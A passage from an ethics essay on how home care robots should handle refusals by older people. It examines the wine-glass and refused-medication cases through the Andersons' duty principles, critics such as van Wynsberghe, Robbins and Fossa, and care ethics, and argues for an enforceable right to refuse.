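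Schicktanz and Schweda propose adding empowerment, which concerns who holds power. They distinguish power over other people from the power to pursue one's own goals. In the tablet case, someone other than the resident has usually decided that a robot will manage her drugs, which refusals it will report, and who will read the reports. This arrangement is the same whether or not the robot notifies the nurse, so it cancels out of the duty differentials, and the Andersons' method can't take it into account. A robot could therefore score every refusal correctly within an arrangement the resident never accepted.

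Schicktanz and Schweda want to extend the principles rather than abandon them. They also warn that attempts to empower people can create new forms of domination, so giving a resident a control panel is not enough if she needs the staff's permission to use it.

### The fourth glass of wine

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins test the case for moral robots using the example of an older person at home who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. The person may be misusing the robot by having it contribute to an unhealthy choice, or the robot may be good because it does what its user wants. Some machine ethicists argue that moral reasoning would enable robots to prevent their own misuse. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that designers would first have to know what counts as misuse, which often depends on the person and the context. They prefer "safe robots" with no moral reasoning and call for a moratorium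 on selling robots that are said to have it.

In their part of the joint reply, the Andersons answer that this is an ordinary conflict of duties. Respect for autonomy favors bringing the wine, and preventing harm favors declining. They think a learned principle should resolve the conflict, with important input from the patient's doctor. For example, the doctor may have told the robot to contact her if the patient drinks more than a certain amount, because the drinking could be a sign of depression or the alcohol could react dangerously with his medication. They say the robot should then contact her and not bring the wine.

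This shows that a robot can respond definitely and explainably to a case that seems impossible to resolve in the abstract. The response also gives proper weight to a medical fact that the patient may not know. But it depends mostly on the doctor's instruction, which covers less than the Andersons suggest. The doctor asked to be contacted but did not tell the robot to withhold the wine, so the robot could bring the glass and also send the message.

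The doctor's two possible reasons call for different responses. If the wine could react with his medication, the robot should warn him at once. If he may be depressed, someone should ask how he is, and he is unlikely to be more willing to talk after a robot refuses him a drink. The Andersons don't say whether he agreed to any of this. A doctor can advise a competent man about drinking, but that doesn't give her authority over what he drinks in his own home.

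The other contributors to the reply reach different answers. The philosopher Erica Neely thinks the answer depends on the robot's purpose. A robot that serves as an extra pair of hands should bring the wine, just as a reaching tool picks up whatever its owner wants. A robot that someone has accepted to look after their health should probably decline, but perhaps should bring the wine if the person is dying and it would comfort them. Poulsen would always put wellbeing before pleasure. Under the Andersons' own rule about cases where ethicists disagree, the robot should probably leave the wine to a human.

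Fabio Fossa, another contributor, challenges the idea of the "safe robot" by imagining a patient who is very weak but whose judgment is sound. She decides to stop eating, and her robot keeps feeding her without physically hurting her. The robot is safe, but it is doing something wrong. This is a good argument against the view that safety is enough, but it doesn't prove that the robot must be able to reason about ethics. Its designers could make it stop whenever she refuses food, which would make it an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense.

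### What care ethics says when she still refuses

Van Wynsberghe herself raised the problem of refused medication in the University of Twente's article. A robot could offer the drug again, "but when?" She added that it couldn't talk to the patient and convince them, which is less true now that robots can run on language models. EthEl provides a way to time the next offer, though it relies on doubtful numbers. Her own method sets out what designers should look at and has them reassess each case.

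The difficulty is clearest with a resident who understands her situation and calmly refuses insulin. An attentive carer sees both that she needs the drug and that she wants to be left alone. Tronto holds that carers can't excuse bad results by pointing to a professional code, and this seems to favor giving her the insulin, but responsiveness favors stopping. Tronto accepts that "care involves conflict" and that the four qualities do not resolve it by themselves. Pirni and colleagues add two guiding principles, autonomy and vulnerability, but insist that neither takes priority even in extreme conflicts. A designer who turned to care ethics to escape Ross's problem would therefore still face it.

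When a resident refuses help, care ethics favors stopping, finding out what is wrong and changing the offer. This approach would suit many of the refusals that researchers have recorded, but it gives no further direction if people have listened to the resident and she still says no.

Care ethics does not reliably protect an older person from a paternalistic carer. A carer who says "She always says no, but she loves her bath once she's in" may have learned this from years of close attention, or may be making an excuse. Responsiveness is supposed to tell the two apart, but the carer is the one who interprets the response. Some care ethicists also model care on mothering, and mothers override small children's refusals every day. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe admit that the tradition has played down individual autonomy.

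In Eindhoven University of Technology's *The dilemmas of a care robot in the home*, the ethicist Lambèr Royakkers warns that the way a robot handles refused medication could make it authoritarian, "the opposite of 'care'". But Royakkers objects because this would threaten the older person's autonomy, one of the principles that care ethicists wanted to move away from.

The resident therefore needs a right to refuse that doesn't depend on how well anyone knows her, and that her family or an inspector can enforce. A robot can respect this right without understanding her, because it only has to stop. Someone who knows her should find out why she refused.
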